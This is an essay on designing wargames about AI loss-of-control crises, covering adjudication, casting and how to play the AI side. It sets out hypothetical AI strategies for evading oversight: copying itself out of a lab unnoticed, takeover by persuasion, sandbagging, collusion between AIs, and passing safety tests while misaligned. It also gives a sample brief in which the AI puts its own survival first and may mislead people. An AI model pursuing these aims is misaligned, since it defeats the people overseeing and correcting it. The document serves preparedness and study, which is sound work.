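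Players' estimates can also be hard to interpret. Jones (2025) points out in *Expressing Uncertainty* that matrix games depend on how well players express or hide their own uncertainty and recognise it in others. An engineer who doubts that a disconnection would work may sound less persuasive than a confident colleague who knows less. Giving each person a minute to write down reasons before anyone speaks would help quieter players.

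### Combining the methods

Dstl designed *Contested*, which it describes as a matrix game with rigid adjudication, to address these problems. Players choose from a long list of actions, and a booklet gives each action's chance of success and possible effects. Experts reviewed these outcomes, and the designers tested them extensively. The booklet makes sessions more consistent and lets people without wargaming experience run the game, while an experienced adjudicator can still embellish the story. In a loss-of-control exercise, though, any mistaken assumption about AI in the booklet would recur in every session. Players would also have less opportunity to think of a response the designers had missed.

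Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that policymakers might benefit from a longer matrix exercise as AI becomes more capable. But they describe matrix games partly as a way to compare the resources behind different actions, which is closer to rules-based play than Mouat's procedure is.

A hybrid that takes less work keeps free rulings but lets players object. Epstein describes an option in the Long Game Project's exercise software that shows a player the adjudicator's reasoning and allows one rebuttal before the dice roll. Epstein has not tested whether this improves rulings, but a human facilitator could try it with no extra preparation. It might take a minute per action and would catch simple misunderstandings before they affected the rest of the game.

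Designers can also use different methods for different actions. The full-day shutdown exercise has six actions in each 45-minute round. If each took five minutes to argue and vote on, adjudication would use 30 minutes and leave only 15 for planning and negotiation. It would be better to reserve estimative probability for the one or two actions per round that matter most, and settle the others more quickly.

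| Situation | Method | Example from the shutdown exercise | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| An action uses limited time, staff or money | Written rules | A government technical team needs one round to inspect the lab | The rules exclude a sensible plan |
| The question is technical and specialists are available | Expert panel sets the odds | Would cutting these cables isolate the model? | Network experts may know little about advanced AI |
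| People or institutions without a player must react | Matrix game with estimative probability | Do hospitals stop using the model when asked? | The players share the same mistaken beliefs |
| Another player must agree | Ask that player | Will the rival government host the model? | The player doesn't know the role well enough |
| The outcome depends on a hidden fact | Control cell decides privately | Does a shutdown also stop a copy abroad? | The result seems arbitrary until the debrief |
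| A player tries something unexpected and time is short | Free ruling, with one rebuttal | The lab offers to let foreign inspectors watch the shutdown | The facilitator's own views decide the result |
| A rule usually works but doesn't fit this case | Semi-rigid adjudication | The lab moves slowly because the model manages its network | Frequent exceptions make the rule meaningless |
| The organiser wants to compare many sessions | Fixed odds and a list of actions, as in *Contested* | Every group faces the same chance that the lab obeys | Every session repeats the same guess |
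| A long game covers both research and politics | Rules for research and guided judgement for politics, as in *Intelligence Rising* | A version that follows the lab's next few models | The most important rulings may still be improvised |

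## Choosing the roles and casting the players

An adjudicator can only rule on what players try, which depends on who is in the game. There is no agreed list of the people who would matter in an AI crisis. Avin and colleagues experimented with many roles over 30 games and say that the number of groups with a stake in AI, from militaries to artists and criminals, keeps increasing. Most exercises seat about a dozen people, so the designer has to leave out nearly all of these groups.

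### Which roles deserve a player

A role is worth assigning to a player if it includes a decision that could change the outcome and gives the player something to do every turn. The control cell can play any role that doesn't meet both conditions. One example is TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips. The whole industry depends on it, but a game designer who played the Berkeley test of *The Endgame* points out that its player could do little except make chips, perhaps expand abroad and hope that China doesn't attack.

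The European Union team that *The Endgame* dropped had a similar problem. But the role can work in a different game, such as one where a government seeks support for a pause in AI development, because a potential ally then has real decisions to make. At least one of the AI Futures Project's games has had a player for Europe.

Idle players can also distort the results. Boredom explains the attempted coup in *The Endgame* at least as well as public anger does, because the three people playing "The Public" had found little to do until then. The game designer suggests giving players the roles of labour, human rights or anti-AI leaders, each with power over a particular group of people, or letting a crowd of spectators vote in elections. A union leader, for example, could call a strike at a data centre.

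The test applies to each player separately, because a busy team can still contain idle people. The eight roles in *Intelligence Rising* reduce this risk, because the two people in each of the four organisations have different jobs. Dividing the jobs also allows alliances across organisations, such as those Avin and colleagues saw form between the heads of rival AI labs. These couldn't happen if one person played each company.

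The AI Futures Project compresses roles much more. Adler, in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, describes a fellow player as the AI safety ecosystem "embodied in a single person". This saves seats, and the player still has an important decision to make about when to raise the alarm. But safety researchers disagree about a lot, and one player can't represent those disagreements. In an exercise about whether governments act on warnings, two researchers who contradict each other would give the President a harder and probably more realistic choice.

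Designers sometimes have good reasons to include roles with little power. Avin and colleagues acknowledge that their game focuses on powerful actors and leaves out marginalised ones, although role-plays about such groups have built empathy effectively. In September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal welfare movement played a wargame about AGI in Warsaw, and great powers' moves repeatedly overrode their efforts. That would be a poor use of 19 people in a general exercise, but these players were presumably there to find out how their own campaigns would fare.

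### Casting experts or outsiders

Once the roles are fixed, the organiser has to decide whether to look for people who have done those jobs. RAND's four runs show how much the cast can vary even when the scenario hardly changes. Smith and colleagues report the following numbers, in which principals are senior government decision-makers and staff are other officials:

| Current or former position | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
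|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| All participants | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

To find officials, RAND started with people whose current or most recent office worked closely on AI policy. It then added people from agencies whose national security responsibilities AGI might affect, policymakers who had shown an interest in AI, and people recommended by invitees or RAND's experts. The current officials came from the departments of War, State, the Treasury and Commerce, and from the intelligence community. RAND scheduled a session only when it was confident of getting at least ten people with varied backgrounds.

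Recruiting players through recommendations is practical, but it tends to bring in people who know each other and already take AI seriously. The list of departments also doesn't include Homeland Security or Energy, although the scenario involves attacks on water and power systems.

Experts are useful mainly because they know what their job allows them to do and how long it takes. For rehearsing a real plan, there is no good substitute for the people who would carry it out. However, experts may simply defend their department's usual position. RAND asks for only light role-play, in which participants represent the interests of their assigned post but aren't bound by those interests and don't have to imitate anyone who has held the post.

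It is less clear that experts notice more problems. All four RAND groups had the same main concerns, such as who was behind the attack and whether more attacks would follow, even though analysts filled 11 of the 12 seats in the third run and none in the fourth. The scenario probably produced some of this agreement, since it asked every group how to prevent future attacks. Still, an organiser who can't recruit officials can probably learn a lot from analysts.

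Avin and colleagues noticed that many players had at least some idea of what a US President cares about and can do, but knew much less about technology chief executives and the heads of AI labs. An organiser with only a few AI experts should therefore give them the lab roles and let someone from outside the field play the President, even if the most senior person in the room expects that role.

Familiarity with a country's politics can make a role harder to play. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that Americans in *Intelligence Rising* struggled to switch between playing presidents of opposite parties. At two years per round, a four-round game would normally include two presidential elections. The simplest solution is for another player to take over as president when the party changes.

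The facilitator can fix some of this before the session. In early versions of the game, the facilitator sometimes met each player for 15 to 30 minutes to develop the role, and sometimes announced the roles and asked players to do their own reading. Meeting 12 players individually would take three to six hours, so the facilitator may want to meet only those whose roles are unfamiliar to them.

### How a role brief can decide the result

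A role brief tells players who they are, what they can do and what they want. It can also affect how they interpret everything else. Avin and colleagues cite one experiment in which people with the same data made significantly different forecasts depending on their role, and another in which players' roles affected how they interpreted briefing material.

A participant in two of the AI Futures Project's games reports that they ended in opposite ways. In "Plan A", the US executive was much more competent and more worried about AI than the participant expects in reality. The United States led an international agreement to pause AI development, and the humans won easily. In "Optimal China", the Chinese government was the competent and worried one, and it also considered American dominance in AI unacceptable. Other players, such as the AI companies and Europe, behaved roughly as the participant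 would expect, and the AIs won easily.

The participant attributes this to the United States having far more bargaining power. If the United States proposes a pause and China refuses, the United States can keep racing and will probably win, so China will accept almost any deal that gives it a share of the benefits. In "Plan A", China couldn't even get economic partners such as Brazil to support its counterproposal, because they were afraid to oppose the United States. In "Optimal China", even if China took safety more seriously than the United States, it had nothing to offer a leading country that wasn't worried about an AI takeover. It also had little time, because the scenario began about nine months before superintelligence.

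This is plausible, but two games aren't enough to establish it. The AI's goals come from a random draw, so the humans may have faced a more dangerous opponent in one game than in the other. Some players may also have made better decisions than others. Kokotajlo agrees that China was in a difficult position, but thinks it could have played more boldly by pushing for a deal early on. If he is right, the outcome partly reflects the caution of whoever played China.

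A better test would keep the AI's goals the same and play every combination of a worried or unworried United States and a worried or unworried China. With 12 players and six hours per game, those four games would take 288 hours of participants' time, without any repeats. Organisers who can't spare that much time should at least publish the role briefs with their results, so that readers can judge how much of the outcome the briefs had determined before anyone made a decision.

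Unless an exercise is meant to explore a particular kind of leader, it is safer to leave beliefs about AI out of the brief. Suppose a President's brief reads: "You are deeply worried about AI and want to pause it." The player already has the answer. An alternative might read: "You can order a shutdown, but the courts may overturn it. Your advisers disagree about the danger, and there is an election next year." This one describes the President's powers and problems and leaves the decision open. (Both briefs are invented.)

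Competence is harder to write into a brief, because players can't become more competent on request. The designer can give a competent government better information or an extra action each turn. Otherwise the facilitator may represent its competence through generous rulings, which nobody else can see or check.

A brief can also make players too predictable. Avin and colleagues ask players to be realistic without being overly conservative, and suggest that about one in ten of their actions should be something they think has only a 10 per cent chance of happening. In the full-day shutdown exercise, where each team takes 12 actions, that would be roughly one unlikely action per team.

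### Updating the cast for late 2026

Cast lists go out of date quickly. Since RAND's exercises in 2025, AI companies have begun to let outside evaluators work inside their labs. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The team has six members, and Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026), but it can't veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

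An embedded evaluator can't switch a model off, but the role still passes the test because the evaluator can decide to warn the public. The lab then has to decide how much of the evidence to let people see. In November, for example, evaluators shared their main conclusions in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them. A President in an exercise could similarly receive an alarming conclusion without the evidence for it, and have to choose between trusting the evaluator and demanding the evidence from the lab.

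The evaluator's brief should specify what the evaluator can access, since this varies between companies. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists four partners: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes sending six people for four months, with access limited to an agreed scope, to investigate whether models try to undermine the mechanisms that control them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. The facilitator needs to know in advance what happens if an evaluator asks for something outside the agreed scope.

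In October 2026 President Trump announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists its other members as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the Office of Personnel Management. The group reports to the President and the White House chief of staff. Its announced job is to coordinate federal work on AI and consult companies and the public, so a designer shouldn't assume that it can order a shutdown. Its leader would mostly have influence by advising the President. Clayton remains director of national intelligence, so one player can cover both posts.

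### A cast for twelve players

Each team gets only two actions per round in the full-day shutdown exercise, so most of the 12 players need work that doesn't require a ruling. The control cell plays the hospitals, the banks, the public and other countries. It also plays the model, unless the organiser wants an AI player.

| Team | Role | Decision that could change the outcome | Work in every round | Suitable player |
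|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | President | Order, delay or lift the shutdown | Question advisers and choose the team's actions | An outsider used to making decisions |
| Government | Head of the AI task force and national intelligence | Which evidence reaches the President | Turn conflicting reports into a short briefing | A former intelligence official |
| Government | Health secretary | When hospitals must stop using the model | Set priorities for hospitals that need help | An emergency planner |
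| Government | Head of technical response | Where to send the three technical teams | Reassign the teams | Someone who has handled cyberattacks |
| Lab | Chief executive | Comply, stall or go to court | Negotiate with both governments | Someone who has run a company |
| Lab | Head of research | Restrict the model or leave it running | Choose the next test of the model | An AI researcher |
| Lab | Head of security | Which connections to cut | Advise colleagues on where copies could be | A network engineer |
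| Lab, but independent | Embedded evaluator | Whether to warn the public | Choose what to inspect and argue over redactions | Someone who has tested AI models |
| Rival government | Leader | Whether to host the model | Negotiate with the President | A specialist in that country's politics |
| Rival government | Intelligence chief | Reveal, hide or exploit a copy of the model | Brief the leader on the other teams' intentions | A security analyst |
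| Rival government | Technology minister | Whether to shut down data centres that may hold a copy | Answer requests for access and help | A technology policy analyst |
| Rival government | Head of the country's leading lab | Pause its own research or race ahead | Bargain with the minister for computing power | An AI researcher or entrepreneur |

If only three of the 12 know much about AI, they should play the lab's head of research, the evaluator and the head of the rival's lab. If two people don't turn up, the organiser can merge the lab's research and security jobs and let the rival leader make the intelligence chief's decisions. The evaluator should remain a separate player even in a small game, because someone who also played a lab executive would be on both sides of the negotiation over redactions.

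## Representing the AI system in the game

No one in the cast of 12 plays the model at the centre of the crisis. The control cell decides its actions, as well as those of the hospitals, the banks and the public. The designer could instead script the model's actions in advance, or let one person, a small team, everyone at the table or an online crowd choose them. Whoever chooses has to make decisions for something that may be much cleverer than they are.

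### Who plays the AI

RAND's exercises use a scripted AI instead of an AI player. Smith and colleagues gave participants prepared briefings on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and these contained everything the agents did. A script needs no extra staff and can stay the same from run to run, which makes groups easier to compare. Its writers can also spend weeks on the AI's plan and ask specialists to check it, whereas an AI player has only minutes. But a scripted AI can't respond to what participants do. If the President's advisers think of a clever way to isolate the agents, the second briefing still reports the same setbacks.

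A facilitator can play the AI, which lets it respond to the players without adding another player. In *Intelligence Rising*, for example, the facilitator decides how safe an advanced system turns out to be. But the same person then chooses the AI's actions and rules on whether they succeed. Players who suspect the facilitator of wanting the AI to win have no good way to check.

The AI Futures Project avoids this by giving the AI to one player. A single person can keep a plan secret and doesn't need a meeting to change it, which helps when each half-hour round covers several months. But the quality of the opposition depends on that person's skill and their energy over six hours. They may also have to run more than one AI. In one of the project's games, the AI player played several systems with different instructions, which often conflicted.

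*The Endgame* has a team of three play the AI, so one player might plan while another negotiates with human players and the third follows the news. The game designer who played the Berkeley test suggests that the AI team should begin mostly as spectators. As the labs release better models, the team would gain the ability to launch cyberattacks, persuade people, control money and computing power, and eventually command military units. This progression is sensible, but *The Endgame* has only three rounds, so a team that just watches the first would be idle for a third of the game. The three players could spend that round as junior staff at the labs, where they would also learn what the humans are planning.

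In *The Treacherous Turn*, the players jointly play a single AI and the game master plays humanity. Each player typically controls one of the AI's specialisations and manages its upgrades and insights, according to *Web Tool*, a page about the game's companion software. The game's *Downloads* page lists the specialisations in the introductory scenario as physical, agentic and epistemic theory, which roughly means the physical world, other agents and knowledge. The AI has no digital theory, even though many of the obstacles are digital. In the version the team tested before release, the AI was working in a nursing home and trying to get onto the internet. No player had the obvious skill for this, so the group had to combine the skills it had.

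The game also has a "long mode", in which players spend the AI's compute (computing power) points on computational actions. The web tool records the points spent, the progress of each action and the time elapsed in the game. Players write their plans in a shared log as they think of them, and mark in green the ones the AI has carried out. Any exercise could keep a similar log with almost no extra effort. It preserves ideas that the AI side considered and dropped, which are easy to forget by the debrief.

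This arrangement suits a group that wants to find flaws in a safety plan. It is much less useful for learning how officials would behave, because one game master invents the response of every government, company and person. Kokotajlo notes in *The Treacherous Turn is finished* that the team optimised the game almost entirely for fun, because they thought nobody would benefit from a game they didn't enjoy. An organiser who borrows its rules for a government exercise should check which ones were included to make the game fun.

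Someone commenting on *The Endgame* proposed letting an online audience play the AI, working together through a chat window so that they could think of far more than the human players could. In a half-hour round, 200 people contribute 100 hours of thought, while a team of three contributes an hour and a half. But if each audience member submits one idea and somebody spends 20 seconds on each, reading them all takes 67 minutes. The audience would therefore need to vote, or a small team would have to pick from the suggestions, and the AI might then be no cleverer than that team. An audience member could also tell a human player what the AI is about to do.

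An actual AI model can also play the AI system. When a commenter asked in 2023 whether anyone had invited GPT-4 to play *The Treacherous Turn*, Kokotajlo replied that people should definitely try it. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a wargame for NATO defence attachés with an AI-powered adversary. The crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform near Svalbard, in Norway's exclusive economic zone, and the game covered about 24 hours in five turns. The organisers gave both the AI and the humans incomplete information, and recorded everything the AI produced.

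That AI represented one side in an international crisis, which is easier than representing a superintelligence. The choice of model can also affect the result. Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) describes simulated crises in which Claude was a "calculating hawk", GPT-5.2 was "Jekyll and Hyde" and Gemini was a "madman". Most games involved nuclear blasts, but the scenarios were extreme and regimes often faced annihilation. War on the Rocks, by contrast, describes an experiment in which AI players in a border dispute between two nuclear powers set their own agendas and avoided war twice, even after the experimenters had given one side new tactical nuclear weapons. An organiser who uses a model should therefore name it in the results and, if possible, repeat the game with another one. Nobody should treat a model's play as evidence of what it would do in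 a real crisis, because it is following a brief, like the human players.

| Who chooses the AI's actions | Example | Best suited to | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scenario's writers | RAND | Comparing groups | The AI can't respond |
| The facilitator | *Intelligence Rising* | Games with few staff | One person is both opponent and referee |
| One player | AI Futures Project | A secret plan that changes quickly | Depends on one person's skill |
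| A small team | *The Endgame* | Large games with many human teams | Team members have to agree, and may have little to do early on |
| All the players | *The Treacherous Turn* | Looking for weaknesses in safety plans | One person invents every human response |
| An online crowd | Proposed only | Public events | Leaks, and more ideas than anyone can read |
| An AI model | National Security Institute's Arctic crisis | Running several AIs at once | Results may reflect the habits of one model |

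For the full-day shutdown exercise, one AI player is probably best. This player adds a thirteenth person, and if the AI gets two actions per round like each of the other teams, the number of rulings rises from 36 to 48. The control cell should make most of the extra rulings privately while the human teams are planning. Otherwise, eight actions at five minutes each would fill 40 minutes of a 45-minute round.

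### Playing something smarter than the player

Adler admits that the plans he made while playing the AI were probably all worse than what a superintelligence could have come up with. Any human in that role has the same problem, just as a weaker chess player can't find every move a grandmaster would play.

Whoever plays the AI may miss even strategies that humans can think of. In an online discussion of *AI 2027*, a reader suggested several ways for a misaligned AI to achieve its goals, such as leaking information anonymously or giving more helpful advice to the faction that favoured faster development. Someone who had run wargames of the scenario agreed that these were plausible, but said that none had happened in the games and wondered whether the players had lacked imagination.

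For this reason, an AI victory is usually more informative than an AI defeat. If one person with half an hour to think finds a way around a lab's safeguards, a superintelligence probably could too, provided the adjudicator ruled fairly, which is a big assumption. If the AI side loses, it may only mean that the player played badly. The participant in "Plan A" and "Optimal China" came away thinking that an AI could effectively take over by persuasion before it was superhumanly persuasive, because beyond a certain point everyone important needs AI advisers, but wasn't sure that real AI systems would be as persuasive as the ones in the games.

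The simplest way to make the AI side stronger is to give it more people or more time. An early proposal for the game that became *The Treacherous Turn* let the players stop the clock at any time and talk for as long as they wanted, so that a year of the AI's research could take an instant in the game. That works when everyone is on the AI's side. But in a game with 12 human players, a ten-minute pause in each of six rounds would waste a total of 12 hours of their time. The AI player can get the same benefit without holding up the others by planning during lunch and the breaks.

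The AI player could also have advisers. A network engineer could tell them which escape routes are realistic, and a former political adviser could suggest which officials to approach and how. But these advisers can't also play humans. If an organiser has only three AI experts and assigns one to the AI, two are left for the three human roles that most need them. The AI player could instead ask a language model for ideas, as long as the exercise doesn't involve information that participants can't share with an outside company.

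A similar approach is to have the best strategist in the room play the AI. In one early idea for a video game, anyone who built a supercomputer would summon a more skilled player from the internet, who might or might not secretly be on their side. Crisis exercises don't have skill rankings, but organisers often know which of their regular players tends to win. They may be reluctant to cast that person as the AI if it leaves a weaker player as President.

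The third remedy is to have the AI player state an aim and let the adjudicator supply the means. For example, the player might write, "By the end of this round, I want a copy running outside the lab without the head of security noticing." The adjudicator sets the odds and, if the attempt succeeds, works out how it happened. This allows the AI to do things its player doesn't understand, just as an actor can play a surgeon without knowing how to operate.

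The adjudicator isn't a superintelligence, and may not be able to explain how the AI succeeded. But if the explanation is just that the AI found a way, the human players can't learn anything about prevention, and may feel that the AI has magic powers. A useful rule is that every success must leave at least one trace that a human player could find, such as an unexplained payment to a cloud company. The adjudicator should also reject aims that amount to winning the game, such as "take over the world", and ask for a series of smaller aims, each of which can fail.

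The fourth remedy is for the control cell to show the AI player each human team's written orders before the AI player chooses its own. A very capable system could predict many of the humans' decisions, or it might learn of them directly because lab staff would be using it to write their emails. Sharing the orders takes almost no preparation and makes an average player much harder to surprise.

It can also be unfair. If the President's team has met in a room without any electronic devices, there is no obvious way for the AI to know exactly what they decided. It is better to reveal only the plans that pass through systems the AI can reach. The human teams can then protect a plan by keeping it offline, but must do without the AI's help in preparing it. That gives them a real choice about how much to rely on a system they don't trust. (How to pass hidden orders around the room is a question about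 secrecy in general.)

The proposal behind *The Treacherous Turn* also included tokens that let the AI undo an action that had gone badly. In the story, the AI foresaw the failure and never tried the action. If every attempt has an independent 50 per cent chance of success, one token raises the AI's chance to 75 per cent and two raise it to about 88 per cent. In a mixed game, the humans have already seen the failed attempt and can't forget it, so undoing works best for actions that the control cell has ruled on privately.

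All of these together would probably make the AI unbeatable, so the humans' decisions would not matter much. In the full-day exercise, the AI player could start by stating aims and seeing any plans that pass through the lab's network. If a trial run shows that the humans still win easily, the organiser can add an adviser.

### What counts as one AI

The designer has to decide which copies and models share a player. An AI company can run many copies of a model at once, and rival labs have their own models. Copies of a model all have the same weights, the numbers it learns in training, but each can receive a different system prompt, the instructions an operator gives a model before it starts work.

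One player can control several copies of the AI if the copies have the same goals and can communicate. If they lose contact, the player should no longer be able to coordinate them. In the early proposal for *The Treacherous Turn*, the game master took some of the players into another room to represent the copies that had been cut off. A single player can't be split up this way, so in the shutdown exercise, the AI player could write the foreign copy's orders before the lab disconnects its network, and the control cell would follow them until the copies are back in contact.

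Copies with different instructions are harder to represent, because it isn't clear which of their goals come from training and which from the prompt. In the "Optimal China" game, one of the AI's goals was to follow its specification, and the players used OpenAI's published Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. To the extent that the AI wanted to comply, it ranked principles such as human rights above obeying the system prompt. When a power struggle broke out at a US lab, it mattered who physically controlled the computers and could write the prompt, which would not have come up in a game with a single, undivided AI.

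A reader of the participant's account thought the game should have represented much more variety among AIs. The reader expects most of a future AI's goals to come from its prompt and the software around it, with the developer's published principles acting mainly as limits. On this view, there will be thousands or millions of equally intelligent AIs with different goals, and a game with one to four AIs leaves out nearly all of that variety.

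Someone involved in the game replied that it had included thousands or millions of AI factions, but that the top five controlled about 90 per cent of the world's compute, money and access to powerful people. The AIs in OpenAI's data centres had essentially the same system prompt and worked together. They made up 20 per cent of all AIs at the start and slightly more than half at one point. So it was reasonable, as a first approximation, to model one to four factions, plus many minor AIs that could cause trouble or raise warnings.

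The reply is persuasive as a practical matter, since nobody can write a million briefs. But the 90 per cent figure came from the organisers' expectations about how concentrated computing power will be, not from the play of the game. A designer who expects cheap open models to spread everywhere would choose a lower number. A faction's share of resources may also be a poor measure of its importance in a loss-of-control crisis, where information can matter more than money. For example, a copy that schedules operations at one hospital has almost no computing power, but it could change the President's decision by telling the staff that the lab's model has escaped. Another reply in the same discussion includes a similar concession, that the general public's AIs hardly affected the outcome but could have if development had paused.

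A reasonable compromise is to assign players to the largest factions and have the control cell represent the rest. Once per round, the control cell can ask whether any minor AI has a reason to act and knows something a human team would want to know. This takes a minute or two and keeps minor AIs available as a source of warnings.

Each rival lab's model needs its own player if the exercise is about whether AIs would cooperate against humans. When one person plays them all, they can reach an agreement without negotiating, which makes collusion look easier than it might be. Separate players can also produce results that a designer would be unlikely to script. In one tabletop exercise, all the AIs were misaligned, and they basically refused to improve themselves rapidly because they had the same alignment problem as the humans and didn't think they could control the resulting superintelligences.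 This couldn't have happened in a game where better AI arrives on a fixed schedule.

Language models become more attractive when an exercise has several AIs to represent and few people to play them. *AGI multi-agent alignment simulation* uses them to play four AI companies that compete for compute, capital and influence in yearly steps. The same approach could supply a dozen minor AIs, each with different instructions, although someone would still have to read their output and decide what matters.

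### What to put in the AI player's brief

The brief should state in its first line whether the AI is acting for itself or being misused by people. Some players at the Berkeley test of *The Endgame* couldn't tell which was happening. The two situations call for different responses. Police can arrest criminals and a lab can cut off their access, but neither helps much against a model that is acting on its own and has copies elsewhere. If the AI team is also confused, it may play an AI acting for itself in one round and a group of hackers in the next, and nobody will be able to tell afterwards which crisis the other players were responding to.

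Human players don't necessarily have to know who is behind an attack. RAND's participants, for example, at first had to discuss the attack without knowing. But the AI player and the control cell must always know. If an exercise also needs hackers, they should have their own brief, or the control cell should play them.

Kokotajlo jokes that game masters will soon just tell players today's date and the name of the latest AI system, add that they are secretly misaligned, and ask what they do. That could work for an evening among friends who have read a lot about AI. A player in a government exercise needs more help, including a clear idea of what the AI can't do. This invented brief is for the full-day shutdown exercise:

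| Part of the brief | Text for the player |
|---|---|
| Identity | You are the lab's newest model. You act for yourself, and no person is secretly directing you. |
| Goals | You want hospitals and banks to get excellent service from you. You also want at least one copy of yourself to keep running. If you can't have both, choose the copy. |
| Limits | You won't kill anyone or knowingly put a patient's life at risk. You may mislead people, but you won't forge a doctor's instructions. |
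| Knowledge | You know the lab's test plans and can read anything on its network. You don't know what people say in rooms without devices, or what the rival government's leading lab has built. |
| Control in stage 1: inside the lab | You run the hospital and bank services and manage the lab's network. You can talk to lab staff and to customers. |
| Control in stage 2: a copy abroad | You also control one rented data centre and enough money to pay for it for two rounds. If the lab disconnects you, your copies can't communicate. |
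| Control in stage 3: adviser to governments | You also advise one member of each government team and can read the plans they share with you. You can't give orders to officials or the armed forces. |
| Actions | State up to two aims per round in writing. The control cell will decide whether you achieve them, and how. You may talk to any player who has access to you. |
| Record | For each aim, write one sentence explaining why you want it. The control cell will read these out in the debrief. |

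The control cell tells the player when a new stage begins. The pace of the stages depends on the designer's assumptions about AI progress. The stages here describe only what the AI controls. A more capable system would also succeed more often, and the game needs separate rules for that.

These goals usually agree, so the AI can be sincerely helpful for several rounds. They conflict when someone proposes a complete shutdown. A brief with a single goal, such as escaping whatever the consequences, would leave the player with less to decide and make the AI easier for everyone else to predict. If the organiser of a real session draws the goals at random, the rest of the brief should work with any goals that could come up.

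The limits stop the player from beginning with a massacre, but they also make the AI harder to catch. In "Optimal China", the AI wanted power but had ethical constraints. The US labs' safety testing focused mainly on flagrant misbehaviour, which this AI would have avoided, so the labs didn't discover that it was misaligned. The lab's head of research could make the same mistake in the shutdown exercise, and the debrief would be a good time to discuss which test might have worked.

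Written reasons for the AI's actions are useful because the other players see only what it does. If the AI warns a hospital about a coming shutdown, it might be protecting patients or recruiting an ally. Unless the person playing the AI records their reason at the time, they may give a tidier explanation at the end of the day than the one they had in mind.

### Whether players will expect a villain

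One objection to including an AI player is that it reveals the threat in advance. Participants who see a card marked "AI" at the table may expect a takeover attempt and treat every offer of help as a trick. The exercise is then a poor test of whether officials would notice a loss of control, because they suspect one from the start.

Players may expect the AI to be hostile, and the usual reply is that its goals may turn out to be benign. The AI Futures Project draws the AI's goals from a range that includes aligned goals and mixtures of good and bad ones, so its players can't safely assume the worst. This reply doesn't apply to *The Treacherous Turn*, where the AI is always misaligned.

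Other players may distrust an AI even when its player has drawn benign goals. In one exercise, according to a second-hand story, the Western powers had an aligned AI but didn't know it. Whenever they tried to find out what it could do, it announced that it was sandbagging, or deliberately performing below its real ability. The other Western players were horrified and assumed it was misaligned. The AI player explained afterwards that the sandbagging was meant to smooth the arrival of AGI.

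The story partly supports the objection, since the players suspected an AI that was on their side. But their suspicion was reasonable, because hiding abilities from developers is a serious warning sign whatever the AI's reasons. A real government would have to decide what to do without a debrief to explain those reasons. Some distrust is therefore realistic, and the designer should mainly worry about distrust caused by the seating plan.

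If the AI does ordinary work, human teams have something to lose by refusing to deal with it. In the shutdown exercise, hospitals depend on the model, and the lab's staff could ask it to summarise reports or suggest where a copy might be hidden. The organiser should also say at the start that the AI may or may not be misaligned, and this has to be true. If the same officials come back for a second exercise and the AI is hostile again, they will stop believing the organiser.

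A player who draws benign goals also needs enough to do, or they may get bored and start plotting, as "The Public" did in *The Endgame*. Designers could make an aligned AI choose between obeying the lab and warning the government, or have it persuade frightened officials not to cut off a hospital too quickly.

An exercise with no AI player can still cast the AI as the villain. In RAND's exercise, nobody plays the AI, but participants discuss a scenario in which rogue AI agents have attacked the whole world. An organiser who wants to avoid prejudging the AI should check the opening scenario as well as the player roles.

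## Deciding whether the AI is misaligned

Players can only be right or wrong to distrust the AI if somebody has decided its goals. The designer can choose them before the session, roll dice at the start, let the players' safety work change the odds, or leave them open until a lab deploys the system. The choice affects whether players can prevent misalignment and whether there is anything for their tests to detect.

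### Fixing the answer in advance

The AI in *The Treacherous Turn* is always misaligned. RAND also wrote rogue agents into its scenario, so all four groups that Smith and colleagues describe had a similar crisis to discuss. If a dice roll had decided whether the AI was misaligned, some groups might have spent their two hours without one.

This option is best for a short exercise or one that compares policies. Its main weakness is that a designer who always makes the AI misaligned can't find out whether officials overreact. The designer could instead have the AI do what its developers and users intend, but give officials ambiguous evidence about it. In the full-day shutdown exercise, this would show whether the President switches off a harmless system that hospitals need.

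### Drawing the answer at random

The AI Futures Project uses dice to decide whether the AI is misaligned, which is how Adler came to play an AI that put its own survival first. The project's team, like Adler, believes that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as intended. If the first powerful AI shares human values, that will be partly luck, so dice represent the situation fairly literally. They also prevent the organiser from choosing the AI's goals to get a preferred ending.

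*AI 92 Behind the Curve* (Mowshowitz, 2024) describes a game with a much luckier opening roll. Mowshowitz played the head of OpenAI in a takeoff scenario that Kokotajlo designed. The roll gave the AIs something close to true morality, and Mowshowitz mostly credits it for the game ending well. The humans did agree to pause AI development at the end, but the pause wasn't strict enough to work, and misaligned AIs would presumably have prevented a stricter one. Mowshowitz also thinks the AIs would be far more likely to be misaligned in that scenario.

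So the same human decisions could have led to a good future or a catastrophe, depending on one roll. The game was still informative because some of what happened didn't depend on the AIs' values. The players handed more and more decisions to the AIs because anyone who held back would lose to someone who didn't, and the AIs only had to appear helpful for this to happen. But a report that the humans won means very little unless it also gives the result of the roll.

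### Why degrees work better than yes or no

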